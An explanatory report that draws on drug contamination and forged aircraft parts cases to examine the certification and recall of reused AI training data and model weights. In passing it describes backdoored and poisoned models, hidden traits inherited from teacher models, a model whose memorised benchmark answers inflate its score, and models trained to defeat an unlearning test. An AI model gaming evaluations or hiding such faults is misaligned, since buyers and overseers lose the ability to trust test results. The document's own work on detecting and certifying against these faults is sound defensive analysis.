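The plastic recycling scheme depends on chemists knowing what kinds of contaminant to expect and on recyclers keeping honest records. In other industries, regulators or buyers have wrongly relied on similar knowledge or records, and bad material has passed with its paperwork in order. This happened with a blood pressure drug, a blood thinner and spare parts for jet engines.

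### Solvents that met their specification

In June 2018, a customer of the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai investigated an unexplained signal in a lab test of valsartan, a common blood pressure drug. The cause was NDMA, a probable human carcinogen in the nitrosamine family of chemicals. Recalls began the next month. The FDA's recall notice, reproduced in Raw's *FDA Overview Control of Nitrosamine Impurities in Human Drugs*, called the impurity unexpected and suggested that a change in the manufacturing process had caused it. The FDA later sent Huahai a warning letter for failing to prevent the contamination, although the company may have been following "current industry practice", according to Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination*.

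Other companies' valsartan became contaminated through recycled solvent. Chemists make a drug's active ingredient in a liquid solvent, which the factory can then distil and reuse. FDA's *Control of Nitrosamine Impurities in Human Drugs* (2024) explains how reused solvent can introduce nitrosamines. Used solvent may contain amines left over from the reaction. If the factory adds nitrous acid to destroy another leftover chemical, the acid can react with the amines to form nitrosamines. Distillation separates liquids by boiling point, so it doesn't remove a nitrosamine that boils at about the same temperature as the solvent. The recovered solvent can then contaminate a drug whose own manufacturing process would not normally produce nitrosamines.

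Before a batch leaves a factory, the maker tests it against a written specification. Nitrosamines are harmful in such small amounts that the usual tests were unlikely to find them. The FDA sets a limit on how much of each one a patient may take in a day, and converts it into a limit for the drug:

limit in parts per million = daily intake limit in nanograms / largest daily dose in milligrams

The intake limit for NDEA, another nitrosamine, is 26.5 nanograms a day. The largest daily dose of valsartan is 320 mg, so the drug can contain at most about 0.08 parts per million of NDEA. International guidelines for ordinary impurities generally require a maker to report one only when it reaches 0.05 per cent, or 500 parts per million, which is about 6,000 times the NDEA limit. Contamination also varied between batches from the same process, so even a sensitive test of one batch could miss it.

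Lantech, an Indian company, recovered solvent for a valsartan manufacturer. In December 2018, the manufacturer told Lantech that it had found NDEA in the recovered solvent. FDA inspectors visited the following March, and FDA's *Lantech Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2019) lists what they found. Lantech had no logbooks showing what its shared tanks had held or when anyone had cleaned them. It had never validated its recovery process, and it routinely deleted its solvent test data after three months. It also had no procedure for investigating unknown peaks, which are signals on a test chart from substances nobody has identified.

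Lantech replied that no batch had failed its release specifications, but those specifications did not cover nitrosamines. The company also said it had not known the details of its customer's process that would have helped it predict the problem. The FDA held that Lantech was responsible for finding out. By then, the agency had put the company on an import alert, and Lantech had stopped recovering solvents for customers.

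One of those customers was Mylan, according to Pink Sheet's *Mylan Warning Letter Exposes Challenges In Valsartan Supply Chain Chemistry*. Mylan had assessed its own process and had expected no nitrosamines. By December 2018, it had recalled every batch of its valsartan ingredient after tests showed that most exceeded the NDEA limit. FDA's *Mylan Laboratories Limited* (2019) reports that one recovered solvent contained 3.38 parts per million, more than 40 times Mylan's limit. Several contractors had supplied contaminated solvent, and Mylan had no record of which tanks had stored it.

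Mylan stopped buying recovered solvent for valsartan and began recovering its own, maintaining that its process could not produce nitrosamines. Its own trial then found NDMA, as well as NDEA above the limit. Mylan thought the most likely cause was equipment that had previously held material meant for destruction. If so, Mylan may have been right about the chemistry but did not consider what else the equipment had been used for. It went back to fresh solvent. In August 2020, FDA's *Mylan Laboratories Limited* (2020), a warning letter to another of the company's plants, again raised concerns about its control of recovered solvents.

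PharmaCompass' *Mylan's troubles run deep* reported that European authorities suspended Mylan's certificate of suitability for valsartan. This certificate confirms that the tests in the European Pharmacopoeia, an official book of drug standards, are adequate to control the quality of a particular maker's ingredient. At the time, the valsartan tests did not include one for nitrosamines.

The FDA now advises manufacturers to assess every synthetic drug ingredient for the risk of nitrosamines, run sensitive tests if they find a risk, and report any changes they make to reduce it. The guidance, last revised in September 2024, is not legally binding. It has specific advice on recovered materials:

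- A manufacturer should reuse a recovered solvent only in the process it came from, at the same step or, if it is pure enough, an earlier one.
- The solvent should meet appropriate standards before reuse.
- A manufacturer that hires a recycler should audit how the recycler has validated its cleaning.
- Manufacturers should ask their suppliers whether purchased materials are recovered.

The FDA has also found nitrosamines in fresh solvents that picked them up from shipping tanks. It faulted Mylan for not promising to test both fresh and recovered solvents.

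A release specification covers only contaminants that someone foresaw. A data supplier could make the same defence as Lantech by truthfully reporting that no file had failed a search for listed test questions and known illegal images. The files might still carry a hidden trait from a teacher model. The supplier can reduce this risk by investigating unexpected results, as the FDA expects drug makers to do with unknown peaks. Anthropic did this when it traced unexpected Russian answers from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to faulty training examples. An unusually high rejection rate in a filter should be investigated too.

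The FDA advises keeping recovered solvent within one process so that one product's contaminants don't reach another. This advice would be less useful for AI, because hidden traits pass most readily between models that share a base. A company that reused generated data only within its own family of models might make the problem worse.

### A contaminant that worked like the drug

Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is extracted from pig intestines. Its contamination in 2007 and 2008 shows how a contaminant can pass a test by having the property that the test measures, although heparin was not a recycled input.

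Late in 2007, dialysis patients in the United States began having severe reactions, including sudden drops in blood pressure, within minutes of receiving heparin. *Outbreak of Adverse Reactions Associated with Contaminated Heparin* (Blossom, Kallen and colleagues, 2008) identified 152 reactions in 113 patients across 13 states between November 2007 and January 2008. Most had received heparin from the US company Baxter, whose active ingredient came from China. Baxter began recalling the heparin in January. The most widely quoted number of deaths, 81, comes from reports to the FDA. Many of the patients who died were already seriously ill, so the reports do not prove that heparin caused every death.

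The contaminant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate. Ordinary chondroitin sulfate is a cheap substance that manufacturers extract from animal cartilage. Like heparin, it is a long chain of sugars with sulfate groups attached. Adding more sulfate groups makes it behave more like heparin, at perhaps a hundredth of the cost. The oversulfated form does not occur naturally, so investigators suspected that someone had added it to save money.

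The official US test of heparin's strength measured how well a sample stopped sheep plasma from clotting. The contaminant also slows clotting, so it added to the measured strength. Suppose the standard requires 140 units of activity per milligram, pure heparin has 180, and the contaminant has 40. If a fraudster replaced a quarter of the heparin with an inert powder, the mixture would have 135 units and fail, but with the contaminant it would have 145 and pass. The official identity tests did not distinguish the contaminant from heparin either.

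An inspection of the Chinese factory might have raised questions, but the FDA had approved it as a supplier without one. Officials had confused it with a similarly named factory that had already been inspected.

Once patients had fallen ill, chemists looked for differences between contaminated and pure heparin that the official tests did not measure. In *Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate is a contaminant in heparin associated with adverse clinical events*, Guerrini, Beccati and colleagues (2008) identified the contaminant mainly by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which puts a sample in a strong magnetic field and measures the radio frequencies to which its atoms respond. These frequencies depend on the neighbouring atoms, so the contaminant produced a signal that pure heparin does not. Capillary electrophoresis, which uses a voltage to pull molecules through a very thin tube at different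 speeds, also separated the contaminant from heparin. In *Contaminated Heparin Associated with Adverse Clinical Events and Activation of the Contact System*, Kishimoto, Viswanathan and colleagues (2008) found that the contaminant triggers the release of substances that lower blood pressure, and reproduced the effect in pigs.

The United States Pharmacopeia, which publishes the official US tests, added NMR and capillary electrophoresis to its tests for heparin in June 2008. In October 2009 it replaced the sheep plasma test with one that measures how strongly a sample blocks the clotting enzyme thrombin. A related test does the same for factor Xa, another clotting enzyme. Heparin blocks both to about the same degree, but the contaminant has little effect on factor Xa, so the ratio between the two results reveals it. Another new test checks that galactosamine, a sugar found in chondroitin but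 not in heparin, is below a set limit.

AI benchmarks can go wrong in the same way as the plasma test. Suppose a buyer will accept a reused coding model if it solves as many of 500 benchmark problems as a trusted reference model, which solves 350. The reused model can solve only 60 per cent of such problems unaided, but it has memorised the answers to 125 of them. It gets those 125 right and solves 225 of the other 375, for a total of 350. This matches the reference model's score, but it is 50 more than the reused model would have solved without the leaked answers. The buyer could discover this by testing both models on problems written after their training ended, on which the reused model would score 60 per cent and the reference model 70.

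The new heparin tests are harder to cheat because a substitute now has to match heparin on several properties. A certifier of models could similarly combine a benchmark score with a search of the training data and a set of unpublished questions. It would still have to expect suppliers to adapt to whatever it publishes. Song and colleagues, for example, trained models to lower the score of an unlearning test.

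### Engine parts with forged papers

A jet engine bolt looks much the same whether it came from the engine's manufacturer or a scrapyard, so aviation relies heavily on records. *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks* (Picken, 2026) describes the main one, the authorised release certificate. An inspector at an approved manufacturer or repair shop checks the part and certifies that it matches the approved design or that the repair was done properly. The certificate identifies the part, the company and the inspector, and carries a tracking number. The company that issued it must keep a copy so that others can verify it. Nobody may fit a part to an aircraft without a suitable certificate.

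Some parts need a much longer history. A turbine disc weakens a little with every flight and could destroy an engine if it broke, so the manufacturer sets a maximum number of flights. Inspection can't reliably show how much of that life a disc has used, so buyers expect an unbroken record back to its manufacture. If the limit is 20,000 flights and the records cover 12,000 but have a two-year gap, nobody can say how many flights remain. Airlines may scrap such a disc even if it looks perfect. Likewise, inspecting a model's weights can't show whether its developer had permission to use a particular piece of training data.

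Between January 2019 and July 2023, AOG Technics, a small British dealer in aircraft engine parts, sold 60,234 parts with false certificates for about £6.9 million. It dealt in parts such as bolts, seals, washers and blades, mostly for the CFM56, which powers many Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 aircraft. Its director, Jose Zamora, ran the business from a home office in Surrey, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*.

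Zamora began by altering genuine certificates. An employee in the maintenance division of the Portuguese airline TAP had emailed about 140 of them. From April 2020, Zamora made certificates from editable copies that a graphic designer had prepared. Zamora also forged shipping documents that appeared to show AOG buying parts directly from Safran, the French company that makes the CFM56 with GE Aerospace. Customers received emails from a "quality director" and other staff who apparently did not exist. Picken called the false certificates almost indistinguishable from real ones.

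AOG also held an accreditation from Transonic Aviation under a voluntary US programme for parts distributors. After the fraud came to light, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, watched Transonic carry out two audits in January 2024 and found that it was not following all the programme's procedures. Aviation Maintenance Magazine's *Protecting Aircraft Parts Supply Chain* (2024) reports that Transonic is believed not to have always audited companies in person.

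A routine technical question exposed the fraud. In early 2023, TAP and CFM International, the joint venture of Safran and GE, were discussing which version of a turbine damper TAP should have received. Around 21 June, TAP mentioned that it had bought the same kind of part from AOG with a Safran certificate, and sent the details. Safran replied that the person who had supposedly signed the certificate did not work there.

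AOG's invented quality director then asked TAP to return the parts for inspection. TAP refused and kept them in quarantine. By 12 July, Safran had confirmed that the certificates for the other parts on TAP's list were also forgeries. By then, TAP had been buying from AOG for more than a year and had received over 34,000 parts with forged certificates. Some of those certificates were supposedly issued by a company that could have identified any of them as fake by answering a single email.

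The parts had gone into 52 engines maintained by TAP, including some belonging to other airlines. Hepher reported for Reuters that CFM's count of suspect engines worldwide rose to 126 in October 2023, including 16 in CFM's own workshops because CFM had bought some of the parts indirectly. Later that month, the total reached 145, and more than half of those engines had already been taken out of service, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

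In December 2025, Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading. The following February, Zamora was sentenced to four years and eight months in prison and banned from serving as a company director for eight years. Investigators put losses at £39.3 million, counting only some of the affected companies. Those companies accounted for £4.38 million of AOG's sales, so each pound spent on the parts led to about £9 of losses. The defence pointed out that some of the figures may overlap.

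Zamora claimed he had believed the parts were airworthy. Picken said nobody could know, because there was no genuine record of an approved inspector examining them. When CFM announced its count of 126, it had received no reports of the parts affecting an engine's operation, but airlines still had to replace them. A bolt might be sound but have no acceptable history, just as a file from an old hard drive might contain no test questions but have no records to prove it.

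In response, regulators removed Transonic's standard from the accreditation programme. FAA's *AC 00-56C*, a draft replacement for the programme's rules, would apply to accrediting organisations as well as distributors. Manufacturers and airlines formed a coalition to prevent further cases. GE Aerospace's *Aviation Coalition Report Shows Progress Implementing Recommendations to Prevent Unapproved Parts* (2025) describes a 2025 survey of coalition members and others in the industry, in which 70 per cent said they had taken steps towards digital certificates and other digital checks. GE also planned a tool to check whether the person who signed a certificate exists, works for the company named on it and has authority to sign, a check that would have caught the signature on TAP's dampers.

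A paper history is only as reliable as the checks on whoever issued it. Model developers can already sign their files cryptographically, which makes it very hard to forge a well-known laboratory's signature. But a dealer like AOG could still sign its own false account of where a dataset came from. If the account names another company as the source, the buyer should ask that company to confirm it, as TAP eventually did. A laboratory could confirm that a checkpoint was its own by comparing hashes, but it would find it much harder to confirm that one of its models had written a dataset unless it had kept records of the model's answers.

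### What would a recall of model weights involve?

After each of these failures, companies could withdraw many of the affected goods because they could trace them. Drug makers give each batch, or lot, a number and print it on the package. The FDA's notice for Mylan's recall lists the affected tablets by lot number and expiry date, so a pharmacist could check the shelf in minutes. Lot numbers also helped confirm what was wrong with the heparin. Blossom and colleagues knew the lot used in 54 of the reactions, and in 52 of those the heparin was contaminated.

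Tracing the engine parts took longer. In August 2023, regulators asked aviation companies to search their records for anything they had bought directly or indirectly from AOG. UK CAA's *Suspected Unapproved Parts* (2023) told them to contact the organisation named on each certificate and to replace any installed part whose certificate was false. In September, the High Court in London ordered AOG to disclose its sales and suppliers, which helped CFM identify more engines. But American Airlines had bought its parts through other dealers and had to inspect its fleet to find the 28 affected engines.

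None of these recalls was complete. The first of Mylan's affected tablets reached the US market in March 2017, 20 months before the recall, so patients had already taken many of them. Tablets eventually run out or expire, and a bolt can be in only one engine, whereas model weights don't wear out and anyone who has downloaded them can make more copies. Hugging Face could remove a faulty model from its site but not delete the copies on other people's computers.

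A developer could publish the hash of the faulty weights, much as a drug maker publishes a lot number, so that users could check whether they had an exact copy. A fine-tuned or compressed version would have a different hash, so the notice would reach its users only if its maker had recorded which model it came from. Suppose a faulty base model has 1,000 descendants, half of which name it in their records. An investigator tests the other 500 with a method that detects 80 per cent of descendants and finds 400, leaving 100 unidentified. The number would probably be higher in practice, because many models run on private servers where outsiders can't examine the weights, and some suppliers disguise a model's origin.

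A descendant model, once found, is also harder to repair than an engine. TAP could fix an engine by replacing its suspect damper, but no one can take a base model out of a model built on it, because later training has changed the same weights. If Moonshot discovered a serious fault in Kimi K2.5, Cursor could immediately stop offering its Composer models, because they run on servers it controls. To replace them, it would have to choose another base and repeat its own training. It could instead try to remove the fault from the existing weights, but it would then need evidence that the removal had worked.

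Recalling a dataset raises the same difficulty. When LAION withdrew its image collection, it stopped distributing the links to illegal images. This did not change the image generators that developers had already trained on the collection, or any data those generators had since produced.

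## What could a certificate for reused data or models truthfully say today?

Drug makers could recall contaminated valsartan because they had labelled every batch. Several laws and private schemes now ask for comparable information about AI training data. Most require developers to disclose their sources or follow an orderly process. One scheme, from the non-profit Fairly Trained, goes further and certifies that a contaminant is absent, but it relies mainly on the developer's written statements.

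### Existing certificates and standards

Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* treats copyrighted work used without a licence as the contaminant. It accepts four kinds of training data: material a rights-holder supplied for training under a contract, material under a suitable open licence, material in the public domain worldwide, and material the developer owns. A licence from a record label or stock-image library counts as consent, even if nobody asked the individual artists. Fairly Trained refuses any model whose developer relies on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, so a legal model might not qualify.

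The scheme is unusually strict about reuse. Any outside model the developer builds on must meet the same requirements, and so must any model that generated synthetic training data. Read literally, the rule applies at every generation, so if one of those models was trained on an older model's answers, the older model must meet the requirements too. Composer 2 could qualify only if Moonshot had permission for everything in Kimi K2.5's training data. Olmo 3 would need the same assurance about QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

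Fairly Trained requires applicants to have a robust process for checking their suppliers' rights and for recording which data went into each model. It reviews each applicant's written description of this process, sometimes asks for more information, and re-evaluates each certificate every year. The published procedure doesn't mention inspecting the dataset or testing the model. That omission matters less for permission than it would for other contaminants, because no one can tell from the text or the weights whether an owner agreed. But a developer that left a source out of its submission might still get a certificate.

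Many products combine several models. An image generator, for instance, may use one model to interpret the request and two more to produce the picture, each trained on different data. Since August 2024, companies with a certificate for one model have had to tell users which parts of the product it covers and which it doesn't, according to RightsTech's *‘Fairly Trained’ debuts tougher standards for ethical AI certification* (2024).

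The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of companies that includes IBM, Pfizer and Nielsen, has written standards for describing a dataset. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the group studied 25 uses of data and cut 53 proposed standards to eight. Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists what a publisher records: the data's source, history, legal rights, required protection, date, type, intended use and restrictions. The publisher must also name the legal entity that created the data, even if another organisation issues the dataset, according to the CDP Institute. In March 2025, OASIS Open's *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance’s Data Provenance Standards* announced a committee to turn the standards into formal technical standards.

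A buyer could learn a good deal from the disclosures these standards require. But a publisher could accurately describe the owl dataset under all eight headings, as number sequences that a GPT-4.1 model wrote for research, without mentioning the sentence in the system prompt that caused the problem.

ISO/IEC 5259, an international series on data quality for machine learning, is mainly about process. One part defines measures such as accuracy, completeness and representativeness, and another sets requirements for managing quality. An auditor could confirm that a company had set targets, measured its data against them and corrected what fell short. But the company largely decides which targets suit its purpose, so it could follow the standard without looking for reworded test questions or testing a student model.

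### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring, and for general-purpose models like Kimi K2.5. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to document where their data came from and how they prepared it, and to check it for biases. The data must be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Article 15 also requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained components. These duties concern the developer's process, so a developer that searched sensibly for a backdoor and missed it would not necessarily have broken the law.

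An amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave developers of high-risk AI more time to meet these duties. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for most uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets, the models that generated any synthetic data, and the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. This coarse disclosure would probably omit an obscure website where an attacker had planted 250 poisoned documents, because the site would fall outside the top 10 per cent.

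A company that modifies another firm's general-purpose model takes on these duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a change is significant when it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If Kimi accounted for a quarter of the computation behind Cursor's Composer 2, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the original, far above the threshold. Most fine-tuning falls well below it. For Olmo 3, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about 19 per cent as long as the earlier training. If time is a fair guide to computation, another firm could have done both without becoming responsible for a summary. Even above the threshold, the modifier has to document only its own changes. However, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the developer's duties for it.

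California's training data transparency law, AB 2013, has no such threshold. Since 1 January 2026, developers who offer Californians a generative AI system have had to post a summary of its training data. The law also covers fine-tuning that materially changes how a system performs. The summary covers the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. It must also state whether the developer used synthetic data, but not which model generated it. Neither California nor the EU requires proof that a contaminant is absent.

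### Who could check the claims?

A certifier needs enough access to check a developer's claims. Two leading laboratories recently gave outside evaluators access, after pledging in an agreement with the White House to allow independent assessment. These evaluators study whether models are dangerous, not whether datasets are clean, but the terms of their access give some idea of what a certifier might get.

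On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

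Redactions can prevent readers from checking a sound assessment. In a separate project, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The terms in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) let the evaluators disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. Readers therefore know that more evidence exists but have to trust METR's reading of it.

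An earlier METR review judged that a risk was probably low without establishing that the underlying fault was absent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had agreed to the review before the October announcement and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review but redacted nothing.

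OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says they may see training data, checkpoints and source code where an evaluation needs them. Access to data would matter for a certifier too, because it seems to have helped a lot in Anthropic's auditing game.

- Apollo Research, a safety evaluator, has a team of six for four months. It will study whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
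- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, a research laboratory, has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish findings.

The restrictions differ too. According to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to.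 In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

There is no settled way to pay for them either. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR takes no payment from the laboratories, but relies on them for access and free use of their models (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

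Someone who posts a dataset on Hugging Face is unlikely to get a team like METR's to examine it. But a dataset is far easier to examine than a whole company, and an independent laboratory with the files, the records and enough computing power could check many claims about it.

### An example certificate

Suppose a supplier sells 40,000 maths questions with worked answers to companies that fine-tune tutoring models. An earlier model with public weights (the teacher) wrote the answers. The certificate names three contaminants: questions from one national exam, maths questions the supplier had no permission to use, and a tendency to give harmful answers, which a model fine-tuned on the data (the student) might inherit from the teacher.

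In the table, "provable" means a buyer with the files can repeat the check and get the same result. "Statistical" means tests on a sample support the statement, with some chance of error. "Declared" means the buyer has to take somebody's word for it.

| Subject | What the certificate states | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The file | The dataset is the file with the attached SHA-256 hash, dated 1 December 2026 in a public log. | Provable |
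| Copied exam questions | No record shares a run of eight words with any of the 1,200 questions on the attached list. | Provable |
| Reworded exam questions | The filter caught 285 of 300 planted rewordings and 228 of 300 planted translations. It removed 57 rewordings from the real data. | Statistical |
| Permission | The supplier wrote every maths question or licensed it for training. | Declared |
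| Teacher's identity | The attached weights, system prompt and settings produced the answers. The laboratory replayed 2,000 of them, using the recorded random seeds, and they matched as closely as honest runs do. | Statistical |
| Teacher's history | Its developer trained it from random weights on public and licensed text. | Declared |
| Teacher's behaviour | Under the same system prompt, it gave no harmful answers to 3,000 ordinary requests. | Statistical |
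| Permitted use | Buyers may fine-tune one named base model with an adapter of rank 8 or 32. They may use the file alone or mix it equally with one named instruction dataset. | Statistical |
| Tests after training | The laboratory trained ten students for each of the four permitted combinations. None gave a harmful answer to 3,000 ordinary requests under the buyer's intended system prompt. | Statistical |
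| Expiry | The certificate ends on 1 December 2027, or sooner if the exam list changes or anyone finds a relevant fault in the teacher. | Declared |
| Notification | The supplier will tell all registered buyers within seven days of learning of a fault, and publish the file's hash. | Declared |

The certificate can prove absence only for copied questions, where the contaminant is a fixed list and the rule for identifying it is exact. For rewordings, the filter caught 95 per cent of 300 planted examples, so the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that its true recall is at least about 92 per cent. The filter removed 57 rewordings from the data and probably missed about three. That estimate holds only if real rewordings resemble the planted ones. The certificate reports translations separately because the filter caught only 76 per cent of them.

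To check which model wrote the answers, the laboratory can use the seed-matching method that Karvonen and colleagues developed for checking companies that host models. A supplier that didn't keep the seeds could offer only weaker evidence. A short addition to the system prompt, such as a statement that the model loves owls, might also change the maths answers too little for seed matching to detect. If the supplier had generated the data on secure hardware, an attestation could rule out such an addition for a buyer who trusts the chip's manufacturer.

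The line on tests after training looks stronger than it is. Ten students answering 3,000 requests each make 30,000 harmless answers, but a buyer will train a new student, and training runs can differ greatly, as Dang and colleagues found. If a share q of training runs produces a harmful student, and the tests always reveal it, the chance that ten independent runs all look clean is

(1 − q)¹⁰

The chance that all ten students are clean is 5 per cent when q, the share of buyers who will get a harmful one, is about 26 per cent. Ten clean students are therefore too few to rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that a quarter of buyers will get a harmful one. To bring the upper limit on q below 5 per cent, the laboratory would have to train 59 students for each combination, or 236 in all.

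The certificate covers only this file, not other batches from the same teacher, because two batches can differ in the traits they pass on. It should also state that harmful answers are the only inherited trait it covers, and that it doesn't cover hidden triggers. It doesn't apply if the buyer trains on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, or chooses a different base model.

For reused weights, the certificate would need a hash of the weights, and the history of the base model would replace the details about the teacher. It could also report a search for triggers, with the detection rate for each kind of planted backdoor and the false alarm rate on clean models. A buyer who compressed or fine-tuned the weights would need new tests.

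### Would partial certificates help?

Supporters can point out that even the declared lines have practical value. If a supplier falsely claims to have licensed every question, the buyer can pursue a named company over a false statement. The US label for re-refined oil works much the same way. The CDP Institute similarly argues for the Data & Trust Alliance's standards on the grounds that companies can't be held accountable for their use of data unless someone can trace a problem to its source.

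Having to complete the certificate may also change how suppliers work. A supplier will have to keep the seeds and system prompt if it needs to reproduce its teacher model's answers, and test its filter if it needs to report recall. Disclosure has already led to at least one correction, after Spiesberger and colleagues found copied ZebraLogic questions in Olmo 3's published data.

The case against is that buyers may remember that a product has a certificate and forget what it covers. Mylan's certificate for its valsartan did not involve a test for nitrosamines, and AOG Technics was accredited while it sold parts with forged papers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raised a related concern about METR's six staff at Anthropic. Krell has seen auditors find real problems in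 the areas they had time to reach, and calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

The danger is greatest when a badge replaces the details. A buyer can work out how little the result in the example proves from the fact that ten students passed, but not from the word "certified" alone. Fairly Trained sensibly requires companies to disclose which parts of a product have no certificate. A similar rule for data certificates could require them to disclose which contaminants nobody tested for.

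Certification may also favour large firms. Fairly Trained charges small companies less, but not in proportion to their revenue. In the first year, a company with revenue just under $100,000 pays $650, about 0.65 per cent of its revenue, while one with just over $10 million pays $6,500, about 0.065 per cent. These fees are small compared with the cost of testing. A supplier that wanted the example certificate to cover ten base models, with 59 students for each combination, would have to pay for 2,360 training runs.

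Liability may add to this advantage. AOG's customers lost far more than a small dealer could repay, so a buyer who wants compensation if a declaration proves false will prefer a large supplier. But small buyers benefit when someone else tests a widely used dataset, since they couldn't afford to test it themselves. If a public body or a group of buyers paid for the tests and published the results, small suppliers would be at less of a disadvantage.

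### Excluding models by origin

A government can also refuse material from certain sources without testing it. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs consider the spread of these models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. The chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among the American companies using the models, and they want the United States to build up its own open models.

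Under such a rule, nobody has to show whether Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor. That helps if the concern is a capable state that controls the developer, since such a state could in theory hide a backdoor from every practical black-box test. But the rule would exclude sound models along with any bad ones, including models that American companies chose because they were cheap and worked well.

A contractor would still have to give officials evidence that its model has no Chinese ancestor, and the available tests are much better at confirming a link than at ruling one out. A supplier can also easily fail to mention the base model, as Cursor did when it first announced Composer 2.

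Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. An American institute trained Olmo 3 but fine-tuned its reasoning versions on answers from Chinese models. A rule that covered only weights would admit Olmo, while one that also covered generated data would exclude it and perhaps any later model that learned from its answers. The narrower rule could miss unwanted behaviours, which Google DeepMind found could pass through a teacher model's answers even to a student model with different starting weights.

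Excluding Chinese models also doesn't keep out contaminants that American developers pick up themselves. Poisoned documents on the public web may reach developers in both countries, and leading American models had been trained on answers from SWE-bench Verified.
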